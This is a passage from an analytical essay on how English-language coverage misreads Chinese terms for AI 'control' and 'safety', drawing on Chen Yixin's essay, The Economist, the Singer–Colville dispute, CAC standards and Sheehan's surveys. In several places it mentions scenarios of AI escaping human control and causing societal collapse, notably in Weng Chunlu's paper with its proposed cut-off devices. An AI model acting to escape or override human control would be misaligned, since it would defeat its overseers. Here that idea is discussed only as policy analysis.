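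Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, described the difference more carefully when he told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". His claim does not cover ministers' views.

### Whose hands?

A German-language article over-read Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September in a simpler way. *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI* ("Now even China is afraid of AI"), published by the Swiss news site Watson, reports that more and more experts in Beijing worry about a *Kontrollverlust*, a loss of control. It presents Chen's essay as the most forceful appeal so far and quotes him as writing that China must keep control over the development and regulation of AI "firmly in its own hand".

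Chen's sentence is about which country has control, while the experts, in the context of that week's American warnings, are worried about whether anyone has it. *Kontrolle*, like kongzhi, covers both meanings, and the article moves directly from one to the other.

The rest of the essay gives no sign that Chen was thinking of machines escaping human control. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that he named six principal risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that he doesn't mention human extinction. His top concern was social stability, which deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" might ruin, and cyberthreats came second. Watson's headline does add "but for a different reason", and Watson then explains that the Party's overriding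 aim is to secure its own power, so a reader who gets that far will understand most of what Chen meant.

### "Controllable" as "made in China"

The Economist read too little into the word "controllable" in *Technological trade-offs*, an April 2026 article on why China's government worries about AI. It wrote that in 2017 Xi said the technology must always be "controllable", "meaning produced domestically under the authority of the government".

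The year 2017 suggests that the source is the State Council's AI plan. Xi repeated the plan's formula in 2018, and The Economist may have conflated the plan with his remarks. Domestic production would solve almost none of the worries the plan lists. For example, a Chinese chatbot can leak a user's medical records as easily as an American one.

The Economist's gloss of kekong as "produced domestically" fits a different phrase, 自主可控 (zizhu kekong, "independent and controllable"), which Xi used of AI hardware and software in April 2025. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German research institute MERICS, connects his call for such technology with American export controls. Even in that phrase, the domestic meaning comes from 自主 ("independent") rather than kekong.

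"Under the authority of the government" is easier to defend, because the state is the most likely controller in China. But readers have to infer this, because it isn't part of the word's meaning.

The gloss of "controllable" as "domestically produced" does not fit a headline that *Science and Technology Daily* ran after the craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people in Shenzhen queued to install in March 2026. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, translates the headline as "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". The newspaper wanted companies to stop exaggerating what AI can do, and platforms to stop telling people that they would be left behind. Controllable anxiety is anxiety that stays within bounds, which is the plain dictionary sense of the word, and the parallel suggests that the same sense applies to AI. Sheehan adds in a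 note that what the Chinese state means by "controllable" is complicated and has evolved a lot over the past decade.

The Economist does mention the other sense later in the article, where it reports that in early 2026 Xi raised, "perhaps for the first time", a potential technical loss of control over frontier AI. So its readers learn that AI might get out of control, but they cannot tell from the article that "controllable" could have meant the opposite of this all along.

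The article also leans in the opposite direction once. It says that recent incidents have heightened "concerns about rogue AI", and one of its examples is a night when more than a hundred robotaxis in Wuhan stopped, stranding passengers on highways for up to two hours. The passengers were in real danger, but the cars had broken down rather than gone rogue.

### Singer and Colville

The most detailed dispute over such wording concerns anquan, which means both safety and security. In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed an AI safety pledge (人工智能安全承诺, rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo). In the official English version, they promised testing for "AI safety and security".

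Singer saw the pledge as a sign of convergence. He found "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking about the safeguards needed against "catastrophic AI risks", and "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. The argument is that if firms in rival countries promise similar safeguards, they probably recognise some of the same dangers, and the two sides have something to negotiate about.

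His Carnegie paper on the safety network helps explain why. It traces the network to an internationally connected group of Chinese experts. After the Bletchley summit, they built a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit China's politics at home. Some of these experts "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risk", though safety remained secondary to economic growth (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). On this account, the pledge is one of several signs of a concern held first by experts and companies.

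In July 2025, Alex Colville responded to a wider belief that China and the West now meant the same thing by AI safety. He was writing on the website of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville also named Sheehan for arguing that the ambiguous word anquan had started to include existential risk. He seems to be referring to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024), which also describes Beijing's safety concerns as tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress.

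Colville agrees that scientists and officials on both sides should talk about catastrophic risks. But he objects to calling this a consensus, because the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, whatever they believe, and because parts of what the Chinese state calls safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

His main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025, to take effect that November. They set out how developers should filter training data and test a model's answers. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The standards list 31 "main safety and security risks" (主要安全风险, zhuyao anquan fengxian). Some match international practice, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

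In practice, this means a model should recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that public art can be a form of terrorism and extremism. Both examples come from sample questions that a key body in the drafting helped write.

Colville concludes that the standards are "probably a fair reflection" of how China primarily understands safety in the pledge, with political security first. Drafting was under way by February 2024, so the companies knew about the standards when they signed the pledge. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. No company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the CAC and passing its tests.

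He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. When he asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. Colville ends by pointing out that some safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in itself, so the Party's version of AI safety may be part of the danger.

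Colville is right about priorities, and Singer largely agrees. He and Sheehan expect political content to remain central to China's binding rules. In another paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), published the same month as Colville's reply, they describe how Beijing prioritised growth and regulatory flexibility after ChatGPT's release so that Chinese firms could catch up.

The inference from the standards to the pledge is weaker. A company can test its chatbot for remarks about Taiwan because the law requires it, and for help with bioweapons because its engineers are worried. Only ten of the 17 signatories helped with the standards. The chatbots' answers show that the companies censor, which Singer had not denied, but not what else they test for.

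Singer's inference also has a gap, because companies may pledge things they don't intend to do. If most signatories never tested for catastrophic risks, the similarity in wording would mean little.

Each of them is right about part of what anquan means, but an English reader who learns only one part will misread documents that use another. A document published two months after Colville wrote helps to show the limits of his reading. In September 2025 TC260, which works under the same CAC that wants models to respect core socialist values, published the principle about risks to human survival. A reader who had decided that anquan in the regulator's documents meant political security would have missed it. The two concerns are connected, because an AI that no human could control would also be beyond the censor's control. Sheehan and Singer suggest this connection when they write of AI that could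 escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

### Evidence that does not depend on the word

Sheehan has twice asked about 12 influential members of China's AI policy community what they fear, without using the words shikong or kekong. In early 2024 and early 2026, he gave them seven risks, including jobs, bias and catastrophic risk, and asked them to rank these by how much each worried them over the coming decade.

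The group ranked jobs sixth in 2024 and second in 2026, when jobs virtually tied with first-place misinformation and both were far ahead of everything else. Sheehan doesn't give a rank for catastrophic risk in either year. It was third at best in 2026, well behind the top two. In 2024 it could have had any rank except sixth.

This ranking is evidence against the view that Chinese advisers think mainly about runaway AI. It is also fairly close to the order in Chen's essay and in the CAC's standards, which begin with information and stability. But a ranking shows only relative concern, so worry about catastrophe may have doubled in two years without overtaking worry about jobs.

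An average can also hide a minority view. In a hypothetical case where three of the 12 ranked catastrophic risk first and the other nine ranked it last, its average rank would be 5.5 out of seven. Sheehan himself calls the surveys "very unscientific" and warns of selection bias. The second survey also predates the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

Weng Chunlu was a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, which trains senior officials, when his paper was published in June 2025. He complains that researchers have considered the dangers of AI only from the perspective of 一般社会风险治理 (yiban shehui fengxian zhili, "the governance of general social risks"). Under this approach, officials watch a danger develop, decide whether to step in, and choose measures to limit the damage. He thinks this takes too little account of what is peculiar to AI, and stops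 too early, because the harm continues after the accident.

He proposes that researchers think of an AI "Chernobyl accident" (切尔诺贝利事故). His worst case is AI that breaks through human control and causes the collapse of values, science and social order. He wants planners to treat this as certain instead of unlikely. His remedies include cut-off devices independent of the software and a power to freeze similar systems worldwide after a serious failure in one place. He also suggests that some people in vital fields should live entirely apart from AI so that it cannot learn how they think, an idea he takes from the science fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*.

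Weng's Party School paper does not equate safety with censorship, though a reader might expect it to. Weng also uses the ordinary sense of control. He wants AI to be 常态可控 (changtai kekong, "controllable in normal conditions"), and his example is a city that keeps a simple offline system to maintain water and power when its newest software fails.

Weng's survey of earlier research groups three kinds of work under the single heading 技术失控 (jishu shikong, "technical shikong"). The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that AI might improve itself faster than people can control. The second is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and colleagues on cleaning robots that learn bad behaviour. The third is an article by the legal scholar Liu Yanhong, who fears that foreign chatbots will spread hostile ideology and infringe China's digital sovereignty. Shikong here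 covers catastrophe, malfunction and threats to political control, so a translator who chose one of these meanings for the heading would misdescribe the other two kinds of work.

Weng's complaint about the literature is somewhat overstated, since he cites Bostrom and a Chinese philosopher, Zhao Tingyang, who has written about humans losing their dominant place to a superintelligence. The paper is also one graduate student's work, not a statement of the Party's position. Still, if Chinese work on extreme risks had been plentiful in 2025, Weng would have had trouble getting the complaint past a journal's reviewers.

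Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), he said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". If many developers share his view, they may write about shikong as something that happens to other people's models.

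Public opinion is less useful. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society. Someone can agree with that and still think a disaster is possible, and the students do not make policy.

### Why readers lean one way or the other

Sheehan's explanation for over-reading is that Americans fit every development into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across most fields. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), he says that when a model misbehaves, Americans ask whether AGI is near, and that China's leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion in the same way. An American with this story in mind will naturally read "loss of control" in its catastrophic sense, even in a list of agent faults.

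Thompson recounts that several AI experts long insisted that China's government and laboratories weren't really trying to build AGI. That belief encourages the opposite mistake, because readers who hold it have little reason to think Chinese officials fear that AGI will escape human control. They look for another meaning instead, and the obvious ones are censorship and chips.

The assumption has become harder to defend. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showing that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank in Washington, says Moonshot has the same goal, though he calls himself an outlier for taking such ambitions so seriously.

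### How common are these errors?

No study seems to have measured how often Western readers misread Chinese passages about control. The cases show that both errors happen, but not how often or which is more common. They are also a skewed sample, because an article that translates 可控 correctly attracts no attention. Colville replied because he thought Singer was wrong, and the gloss in The Economist stands out because it is so definite.

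A proper study could start with a random sample of English articles that quote Chinese documents on AI. Readers of Chinese would classify each original passage without seeing the English, and other people would classify the English without seeing the Chinese. The share and direction of the mismatches would answer the question. The researchers would need more than two categories, because the weapons heading in Framework 2.0 is neither ordinary nor a case of AI escaping. They would also have to classify whole articles, not just single phrases, or they would miss reports like Reuters's, in which nearly every quotation is accurate but the arrangement is misleading.
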